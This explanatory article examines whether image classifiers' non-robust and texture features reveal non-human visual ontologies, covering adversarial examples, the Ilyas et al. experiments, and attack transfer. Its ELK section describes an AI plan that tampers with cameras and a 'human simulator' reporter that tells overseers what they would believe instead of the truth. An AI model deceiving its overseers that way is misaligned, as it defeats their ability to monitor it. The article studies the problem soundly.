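# Non-robust and texture-based features as evidence of non-human visual ontologies

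## What an image classifier learns, and what translating it means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label for it, such as "dog" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its labels match the ones people gave to a large set of photographs. This process doesn't specify which properties of a photograph the network should use, and experiments suggest that it often uses different ones from people. Classifiers can predict labels from patterns too faint or too fine for people to see, and in some tests they go by an object's surface texture where people go by its shape. If this means that classifiers divide the visual world into categories unlike ours (a non-human visual ontology), what they have learned may be hard to translate into human terms. This possibility interests both philosophers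 of science and AI safety researchers.

### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier turns these numbers into a label by way of features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function from an image to a real number. One such function might measure how furry an image looks. Another might add up the brightness of every seventh pixel, a quantity for which no language has a word. In the simplest case there are only two labels, +1 and −1, and the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign:

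$$\text{label}(x) = \text{sign}\big(w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_k f_k(x) + b\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f_1$ to $f_k$ are the features, $w_1$ to $w_k$ are their weights, and $b$ is a constant. With more labels, the network computes a score for each and converts the scores into probabilities.

A deep network learns its features as well as its weights, which are its adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm feeds the network a labelled photograph, measures how far the output probabilities are from the correct label, and nudges every weight to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. The error measure has no term for whether a person would recognise a feature. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

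For most of the 2010s, the standard image classifier was the convolutional network. It slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network whose first layer applies 96 filters, each seven pixels square, to images 224 pixels square. The layer sets negative responses to zero, keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, and passes the resulting maps to the next layer. Four more layers of filters process the maps they receive in a similar way, and the final layers combine the results into a probability for each label.

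Zeiler and Fergus ran the network's operations backwards, from a single strong response to the pixels that caused it, to see what the filters in the middle respond to. The second layer responded to corners and to junctions of edge and colour. The third responded to textures such as mesh, and also to printed text. The fourth responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. Most of these features have ready names in English. One feature in the fifth layer was baffling at first because the image patches that activated it seemed to have little in common, but the reconstruction showed that it was responding to the grass behind the objects. Separately, they slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the most probable label changed to "tennis ball".

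The main alternative design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and processes the patches as a language model processes the words of a sentence. An image 224 pixels square gives 196 patches. In every layer, an operation called self-attention combines information from each patch with information from all the others. A convolutional network has locality built in, because its early filters cover only a few neighbouring pixels. The transformer starts with no information about which patches are next to each other and has to learn this from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this is a disadvantage when training data are limited. Trained on about 1.3 million images, the transformer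 was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of comparable size, but after preliminary training on some 300 million, it matched or beat the best of them. Texture is a local property of an image and overall shape is not, so this difference in design is an obvious possible explanation whenever the two kinds of network behave differently.

### The photographs and their labels

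Much of the evidence comes from two collections of labelled photographs. The smaller, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Researchers train classifiers on 50,000 of the images and test them on the other 10,000. The dataset's makers set the class boundaries by hand, and left pickup trucks out of both "automobile" and "truck" so that the two would not overlap.

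ImageNet is far larger. By August 2014 it held over 14 million images in 21,841 categories. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. Scores reported "on ImageNet" nearly always refer to a subset made for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers gathered candidate images from search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the thing named. A manual check of 1,500 test images found five errors.

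ImageNet has many categories for dogs and few for people. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120 by their own count. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 118 breeds and only three categories for people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Training on ImageNet therefore rewards a network for telling one breed of terrier from another, but hardly at all for distinguishing among people.

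People chose and checked the labels in both collections, so a classifier trained on either can output only human categories. Anything non-human about the classifier must be in the features it computes between the pixels and the label.

### A panda labelled as a gibbon

The best-known sign that something foreign does lie there is the adversarial example: an image that someone has changed slightly, usually without a visible difference, so that a model mislabels it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, credit the discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and others, and supply the picture that most later accounts reproduce. They began with a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each number in the image they computed which direction of change would increase the network's error, and then moved every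 number by the same tiny amount in that direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

In this formula, $J$ is the error, $\theta$ is the network's learned numbers, $y$ is the correct label, and $\eta$ is the pattern to add to the image. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make, here to any single number in the image. Goodfellow and colleagues set it at 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence according to Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). GoogLeNet labelled the added pattern on its own "nematode", with low confidence.

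The same altered image often misleads other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training photographs, so the error is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to mean that classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural images but not on others. Ilyas and colleagues later proposed that the networks use non-robust features, patterns that differ from our concepts but do predict the label on ordinary images. On this reading, the perturbation works by destroying or reversing the link between those features and the label.

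### Three ways for a visual ontology to differ

A visual ontology is the set of categories and properties a system uses to represent what it sees. A person's ontology includes dogs, tails, roundness, gloss and being behind something else. A network's ontology consists of whatever its features track. Calling the two "different" can mean several things, and those meanings differ widely.

A model may have the same concepts as people but give them different weight. Suppose someone edits a photograph of a cat so that the outline stays and the fur becomes elephant hide. People still call it a cat. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* reported that convolutional networks rely on surface texture, and a classifier that does so may output "elephant". People can understand that answer because they also see the hide and know that elephants have it, but they give more weight to the outline.

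A larger difference arises when a model uses a concept that people lack but could learn. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a model trained on 84,743 photographs of the retina told male from female eyes with 86.5% accuracy, at a time when clinicians knew of no distinct retinal difference between the sexes. Doctors may be able to learn the distinction too. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) replies to a paper by Yamashita and others on factors in these photographs from which a human observer can determine sex.

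A classifier can also learn patterns that people cannot perceive or cannot hold in mind. Any image can be split into coarse structure, such as large blobs of light and dark, and fine detail that varies from one pixel to the next. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) describes models trained and tested on images from which a severe filter had removed the coarse structure. The remaining detail was nearly invisible to people, but the models still labelled half the images correctly. Buckner suggests that some features may also escape us because they are spread across the whole image, which makes them hard to grasp however sharp our eyesight. He also points out that a property can be real even if humans cannot see it. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull and dark to us.

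The boundary between a concept people can learn and a pattern they can't perceive isn't fixed. An instrument that amplified the fine detail, or a colour-shifted photograph of the bird, might make an imperceptible pattern visible and therefore learnable.

### Direct translation and its rival

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known statement of the problem of putting a model's knowledge into human terms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems safe, published it in December 2021. It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery, that guards a diamond and is run by an AI system. The system is built around a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record next. People judge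 which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the corresponding actions.

But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or doctors the camera, can produce the same reassuring video as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. A predictor that correctly forecasts the doctored footage must contain, in its internal computation, the information that tampering will occur. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. To extract it, they propose a reporter, an additional output attached to the predictor's internals that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in scenes that people cannot follow.

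Two different reporters would get a perfect score in that training. A *direct translator* works out the answer from what the predictor itself represents. A *human simulator* takes the predicted video, computes what a person watching it would believe, and outputs that. Their answers differ only when the person is fooled, which is also the only time anyone needs the reporter. If the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces them.

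If the predictor used the same variables as people, direct translation would only require finding the right variable and reading its value. The difficulty comes from a mismatch between their ontologies. Christiano and colleagues make this precise by modeling both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets, diagrams in which arrows show how variables depend on each other. The person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor instead has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Translation is still easy in this case, because one can search the points for the diamond and check which of the person's values covers that location. Every human variable is then a function of the predictor's variables.

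That example works because its inventors know what both sets of variables mean, which nobody knows for a trained network. ARC concedes in a note to its report that it has "no precise way to specify what these functions should do" and no firm reason to expect that they exist. Its intuition is that each set of variables corresponds somehow to the real world, and that a correct translation goes from the predictor's variables to the world and then from the world to ours. ARC does not know how to write down that middle step, but doubts that research has to wait for it.

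A mismatch also makes the direct translator harder for training to find, even if a correct one exists. Penalising complicated reporters favours the direct translator only when it is simpler than the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but that model has a fixed size, while the translation gets longer the further the predictor's concepts are from ours. If the predictor works in terms of fields and the person in terms of solid objects, with atoms and molecules in between, a translator must bridge every level. Past some point the human simulator is simpler, and the penalty selects it. A limit on computing time runs into a similar problem, although *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* leaves more room for a clever fix there.

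Christiano and colleagues don't think a clean gap like the one between atoms and objects is very likely. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's internal variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours and may not be anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. They also allow that existing models may work mostly with human concepts, as one would expect if many different learning systems converge on the same high-level concepts (the natural abstraction hypothesis).

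The SmartVault is very different from an image classifier, but the report's formal statement of the problem lists predicting human labels of images as one setting. Suppose a person shows GoogLeNet the altered panda and asks a reporter attached to the model what in the picture counts towards "gibbon". A human simulator would answer "nothing", because that is what a person looking at the picture would believe. A direct translator would have to describe the pattern that changed the score, and it is not obvious which human words could describe it. The person is right about the animal, but that belief does not reveal what the model represents, and neither does the SmartVault owner's mistaken belief about the diamond.

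### The argument in four premises

Put together, the experiments on classifiers and ARC's problem suggest an argument that runs as follows.

1. Image models predict labels from whatever patterns in their training images are predictive. These include surface texture and non-robust features.
2. People do not perceive some of these patterns, and do not rely on others when they recognise things. Very fine detail is an example of a pattern people miss; texture is one they see and mostly pass over.
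3. A model that relies on such patterns has a different visual ontology from ours. The premise is modest if "different" means only that the model weighs shared concepts differently, and much stronger if it means that the model's concepts are closed to us.
4. Where ontologies differ, direct translation is costly or ill-defined. It is costly if a correct translation exists but is long and hard to find, and ill-defined if nothing settles which translation is correct.

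The conclusion is that what an image model has learned will be hard to state in human terms. Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar view without appealing to ontology. They hold that an explanation that looks sensible to people may hide the features a standard model uses, and that anyone who wants explanations both meaningful to humans and faithful to the model has to start with how the model is trained.

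## Non-robust features: definition and founding experiments

The argument's first premise, that image models use whatever patterns predict the label, rests largely on experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. They defined non-robust features mathematically, then trained networks on photographs in which, as far as they could arrange it, only those features predicted the label. Nearly all of these photographs look mislabelled to people, but the trained networks still labelled ordinary photographs far better than chance.

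### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for the two-label case, where the correct label $y$ is either +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues first rescale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images, which makes features in different units comparable. They then call a feature $f$ *ρ-useful*, for some number ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

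Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so the average, which is at most 1, measures how well the two agree. A feature that usually has the opposite sign is just as informative, since flipping its sign makes it useful. Because usefulness is an average, a useful feature can have the wrong sign on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) documents cases in which non-robust features mislead standard models on unaltered natural photographs.

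The second definition brings in an attacker, who may add a change $\delta$ to the image from a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes. A feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The "inf" selects, for each image separately, the allowed change that most reduces the feature's agreement with the label. A *useful, non-robust feature* passes the first test for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker using only allowed changes can therefore make the feature's average agreement with the label negative.

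Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on $\Delta$. In their main experiments, Ilyas and colleagues measure changes by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they allow a distance of up to 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about 0.009 each, or a little over two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. A larger limit would make more features non-robust, and with a limit of zero no features would be non-robust.

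The definition does not mention people. The paper's abstract describes non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but the mathematics does not imply that brittle features are incomprehensible. If the bottom row of pixels in every photograph of a ship were very slightly darker than the row above, an attacker could undo this with a tiny change to the image. The feature would therefore be non-robust, but its description would be easy to understand. Experiments are needed to determine whether the non-robust features in real photographs are like this or much stranger.

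### Ordinary and adversarial training

Ordinary training has no means of distinguishing robust features from non-robust ones. In the simplest version of the error measure, training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y \cdot \Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \, f(x)\Big)\Big]$$

This expression has one term per feature, equal to the feature's weight times its usefulness. Any useful feature reduces the error, and more useful features reduce it more. Ilyas and colleagues chose this version for simplicity and note that the framework extends easily to the error measures people use in practice.

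Adversarial training changes what the network has to minimise. In place of the error on each image, it uses the largest error that the attacker could cause:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In practice, each round of training starts with a search for the allowed change to each image in the batch that most increases the network's error. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the panda calculation in small steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. For adversarial training, Ilyas and colleagues used seven steps, each a fifth of the budget. Relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse now increases the error, so training reduces the network's reliance on that feature.

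### A two-feature example

A simple calculation shows how much an ordinary classifier may come to rely on a fragile feature. Suppose each image is reduced to two independent measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so a classifier that uses only its sign is right 84.1% of the time. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. Its class averages are therefore four standard deviations apart, compared with two for $x_1$, and a classifier that uses only its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

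The best way to combine them is to weight each measurement by its class average divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1 = 1 for $x_1$ and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for $x_2$. The sign of $x_1 + 40x_2$ gives the correct class 98.7% of the time.

If an attacker shifts $x_2$ by 0.2 towards the wrong class, which is the distance between the two class averages, $x_2$ looks as it normally would for the other class. For an image of the first class, the average score drops from $1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$ to $1 - 40 \times 0.1 = -3$. Since the standard deviation of the score is about 2.24, accuracy falls to about 9%. The same shift does little damage to $x_1$, whose sign would still be right 78.8% of the time.

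After rescaling, the usefulness of $x_1$ is 0.71 and that of $x_2$ is 0.89. If an attacker can shift either one by 0.2, these values fall to 0.57 and −0.89. So $x_2$ is useful but non-robust, and the most accurate classifier gives it forty times the weight of $x_1$, the robust feature.

### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this example with any number of measurements. Each class follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with average $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. Both classes share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how much each measurement varies and how far they vary together. The best classifier is

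$$y = \text{sign}\big(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ does the same job as dividing by the variance in the two-feature case. It also defines a distance based on the data, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to the natural variation in that direction. A shift of 0.2 uses the same amount of the attacker's budget in either feature, but by this measure it is four standard deviations in $x_2$ and only a fifth of one in $x_1$.

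Vulnerability in this model comes entirely from the mismatch between the two measures. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions, because the two measures then differ only in scale. The paper calls adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people chose one of these measures, while the data determine the other.

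The model also gives a formula for what adversarial training learns. It finds the true class averages, but replaces the true covariance with an inflated one:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. When the measurements are independent, the formula applies to each variance separately. In the two-feature example, $\lambda = 20$ corresponds to an attacker whose typical shift is about 0.2. The classifier then acts as if the standard deviation of $x_1$ were 1.05 instead of 1, and that of $x_2$ were 0.25 instead of 0.05. The weight on $x_2$ drops from forty times the weight on $x_1$ to less than twice. Accuracy on ordinary data falls from 98.7% to about 88%, but it is still about 79% when an attacker shifts $x_2$ by 0.2.

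Real networks also lose accuracy when they are trained to be robust. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or closely related design. On unaltered images, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate for CIFAR-10, where the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate for ImageNet, where the limit was half that. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labelled 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of attacked ones correctly, while the best ordinary classifier scored 99.5% on ordinary images. More data and larger models help, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, partly because some of those images fool people too. Robustness doesn't logically require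 a loss of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial dataset on which some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one instead.

In the Gaussian model, robust training also changes the classifier's gradient, the direction in which changing the image raises the score fastest. In the worst case, the robust classifier's gradient lies closer to the straight line between the class averages than the ordinary classifier's does. In the two-feature example, the angle between the gradient and this line shrinks from 83 degrees to 55. This matters for interpretation because people often explain a classifier's decision by drawing its gradient as a heat map over the image. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) shows such maps for a kidney scan. The adversarially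 trained model's map highlights the relevant anatomy, while the ordinary model's map looks almost like noise.

For linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, reduced robust usefulness to a subtraction:

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert_*}{\lVert a \rVert_\Sigma}$$

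The first term is ordinary usefulness. In the second, $a$ is the list of weights and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The numerator is the size of $a$ in a measure matched to the attacker's distance, which for a Euclidean attacker is ordinary length. The denominator is how much the data spread out along $a$. For $x_2$ the formula gives 0.89 − 1.79, which is about −0.89 when computed from the unrounded values, as before. The penalty is larger in directions where images vary less, regardless of what the direction looks like or whether it predicts anything.

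Goh applied the formula to the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, after splitting the images into separate directions of variation. The fine-detail directions were less robust and less useful than the coarse ones, and no single direction was both non-robust and very useful. He could make such a feature by adding up many non-robust directions that were almost useless individually, and he thinks this is closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. If so, the useful non-robust features in photographs may be large collections of weak clues. That fits Buckner's suggestion that we miss some features because they are spread over the whole image.

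The Gaussian model clarifies what a useful non-robust feature would be, but it can't establish that photographs contain any. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that on a simple Gaussian problem, training against an arbitrarily strong attacker can still give perfect test accuracy, even when almost all of the training data are in effect mislabelled. Nothing similar happens with the photographs in CIFAR-10.

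### Training on robustified images

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete some of them, so they used an adversarially trained, or robust, network as a filter. It was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional design with 50 layers, whose second-to-last layer holds the features it combines into a label. For each training image, say of a frog, they took a second training image at random and altered it in 1,000 small steps until the robust network's features nearly matched those for the frog. They stored the result with the label "frog". Features that the robust network uses still predict the label in the new image. Any others should be left over from the random starting image, so they should not predict the label.

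They then trained a new network on these images without any attacker and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they built a second set by the same procedure, using an ordinary network as the filter. Robust accuracy in the table is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack within the given budget.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
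|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The robustified images made the network roughly ten times as robust at the smaller budget, although the training procedure did not reward robustness. Stronger attacks, of up to 2,500 steps, lowered its accuracy under attack by no more than two points. The results also held when the new network had a different design from the filter, so the images weren't simply a code for the filter's weights. These results are hard to explain if adversarial examples come entirely from the training algorithm or the network design, because both stayed the same while the images changed.

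But the effect is partial. The network trained on robustified images is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and the gap widens with stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was 61.6% for the adversarially trained network and only 2.0% for the one trained on robustified images. When they used this second network to build a new set of images, the results resembled those built with an ordinary network, which suggests that non-robust features had returned. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a model processes its input as well as on the dataset. The robustified images are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of feature can be cleanly separated, though they are better evidence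 that the data affect robustness.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

The second pair of experiments tried to do the reverse, by building a dataset in which only non-robust features predict the label correctly. Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary network and the CIFAR-10 training images. For each image they chose a target class, which in most cases was not the true one. For a photograph of a cat, the target might be "deer". They searched for a perturbation within the budget that would make the network output "deer", added it to the photograph, and stored the result with the label "deer". A person would still see a cat and think the label was wrong. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

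If adversarial perturbations only exploited quirks of one particular network, a new network trained this way would learn to associate "deer" with a meaningless pattern. Ordinary photographs of deer don't contain that pattern, so the new network should do no better than guessing on them. If the perturbations instead add features that real deer photographs have, the new network can learn something true about deer from pictures of other things.

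In one version of the experiment, the target was a random class for each image. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer", every deer "dog", and every truck, the last class, "airplane". Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal categories into nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect".

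| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. The Restricted ImageNet column is harder to judge because 118 of the dataset's 203 ImageNet categories are dogs.

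The fixed-target scores are lower but more striking. With random targets, an image's visible content gives no information about its label, so the network has little to learn from except the perturbation. However, the perturbation can carry a faint trace of robust features from the target class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that this leakage accounts for part of the random-target accuracy, but saw no sign of it with fixed targets.

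With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly. Every training image labelled "deer" shows a cat, so a network could fit the training set by learning to call cats "deer", without using the perturbations. That network would label an ordinary test photograph of a deer "dog", because all the deer in its training set had that label, and it would score close to zero on the test, well below chance. A network that had learned from the perturbations would answer "deer" and do well. The trained network was right on 43.7% of the test images and gave the answer based on visible content on only 16.2%. It had therefore learned the non-robust features even though robust ones would have served equally well in training, and on balance it relied on them more.

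A control supports this reading. The pattern reversed when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool. The new network gave the answer suggested by visible content 65.5% of the time and the true label only 5.8% of the time. The fixed-target network also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a fresh set of test photographs that other researchers collected, so familiarity with the old test set doesn't explain its score.

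Later work confirms that networks can learn from such images, but does not show that they always prefer the non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, ran the fixed-target experiment with a smaller network and larger budgets. Under a Euclidean budget, his network gave the true label for 33.2% of test images and the shifted label for 27.3%. When the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, the network gave the true label for 23.7% and the shifted label for 40.4%. Both true-label scores are above chance, but which kind of feature dominates seems to depend on the attack and the network.

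The random-target result extends beyond everyday photographs. Mouton and colleagues repeated it on five sets of small medical images. A network trained only on relabelled tissue slides reached 59.2% accuracy on ordinary ones, where guessing would give 11%. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, accuracy was 81.6%, where guessing would give 50%. They didn't run the fixed-target version, so some of this accuracy may come from traces of robust features. They also used adversarial training to suppress non-robust features. This lowered accuracy on tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on slides degraded with noise, blur and similar corruptions. The suppressed features seem to help under familiar conditions but fail under other disturbances as well as deliberate attacks.

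Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that, for wide two-layer networks, adversarial perturbations contain enough information about the target class for a new network to learn from them, whatever the data distribution. The networks in these experiments have far more than two layers, but the proof makes it less likely that their results are specific to CIFAR-10.

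### Why attacks transfer between networks

Non-robust features could also explain why attacks transfer, meaning that an attack made for one network fools others. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed that the fooled networks tend to give the same wrong label. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble one linear classifier, so a perturbation aligned with that classifier's weights works on all of them. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Liu and others showed in 2017 that this alignment doesn't hold for networks trained on ImageNet.

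Ilyas and colleagues looked for the common cause in the data. If photographs of deer contain certain non-robust features, then networks trained separately on such photographs are likely to learn many of the same features. A perturbation that reverses those features will mislead every network that uses them.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on the fixed-target images, whose perturbations they had made with a ResNet-50. Designs that are better at picking up the non-robust features a ResNet-50 uses should score higher on ordinary test photographs after this training, and ordinary networks of the same design should be easier to fool with attacks made for a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from the perturbed images, the more often attacks did transfer to it, even when the count included only attacks that produced the intended wrong label. Five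 designs are a small sample, and the correlation could have other causes. Nakkiran supported the link by building perturbations that hardly transfer at all and finding that they teach a new network almost nothing about the true labels.

More recent studies complicate this account. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compares attacks on the input image with attacks that directly alter a network's internal activity. Image attacks transferred between classifiers almost as well as they worked on the original classifier, but attacks on internal activity mostly didn't transfer, except occasionally in the first layer. One would expect this if networks share features present in images but encode them differently internally.

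*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the internal encoding a larger role. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attack can exploit this because changing one feature disturbs others. In experiments where correlations in the data led two networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data had no correlations and the arrangements differed. The data still matter in this explanation because they shape the arrangement. But the features involved could be familiar ones that overlap too much, rather than fragile patterns in the images.

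Results on adversarially trained networks are the hardest to explain by shared non-robust features alone, because adversarial training suppresses those features and should therefore make attacks transfer less. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive in similar ways and attacks transferred between them, while pairs of ordinary classifiers showed almost no such similarity and only weak transfer. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), perturbations made on adversarially trained networks also fooled a wide range of other models. The paper attributes this to the networks' reliance on meaningful parts of objects, which most other models also use. Transfer is thus good evidence that networks share features, but it reveals little about whether people would find those features strange.

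### The limits of the claim

The title *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* is stronger than the position Ilyas and colleagues defend. They say in a footnote that their findings don't exclude other causes of adversarial examples. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to six sets of comments, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that some adversarial examples are bugs, due for instance to overfitting on a limited training set. But they maintain that fixing these bugs won't eliminate adversarial examples as long as the data contain useful non-robust features and training rewards their use. They also reject the idea that the dataset alone is responsible, since some network designs may be unable to learn these features.

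The formal definition is open to criticism too. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. Goh constructs such a feature by mixing a robust, useful feature, such as one that responds to the blue of the sky, with a large amount of a fragile feature that predicts nothing. The mixture still predicts the label because of the robust feature, but an attacker can reverse it through the fragile one, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature. Yet it contains no new information about the image. If all non-robust features were like this, they would not be evidence of a non-human ontology, because their only predictive component would be one that people already recognise.

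Engstrom and colleagues agree that the definition allows such mixtures, but argue that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as an explanation of the results. An attack on the mixture would reverse only the useless part. The sky would stay blue, so the network would learn to associate it with the wrong label and then fail on ordinary photographs. The network in the experiment succeeded, so at least some of the features the attack reversed must have been predictive in themselves. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition can express. Goh, like Engstrom and colleagues, regards a better definition as an open problem.

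## Rival explanations of adversarial examples

The fixed-target experiment is strong evidence that some adversarial perturbations contain information about ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show where that information comes from. A non-robust feature could be a pattern in the world that people miss, like the contrasts in plumage that birds see and we don't. Or it could be a by-product of the network and its training that happens to correlate with the correct label. The difference matters for the argument about ontology because a real pattern that a network tracks is a plausible candidate for a category we lack, but a by-product of the network isn't a category.

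### Faint traces of robust features

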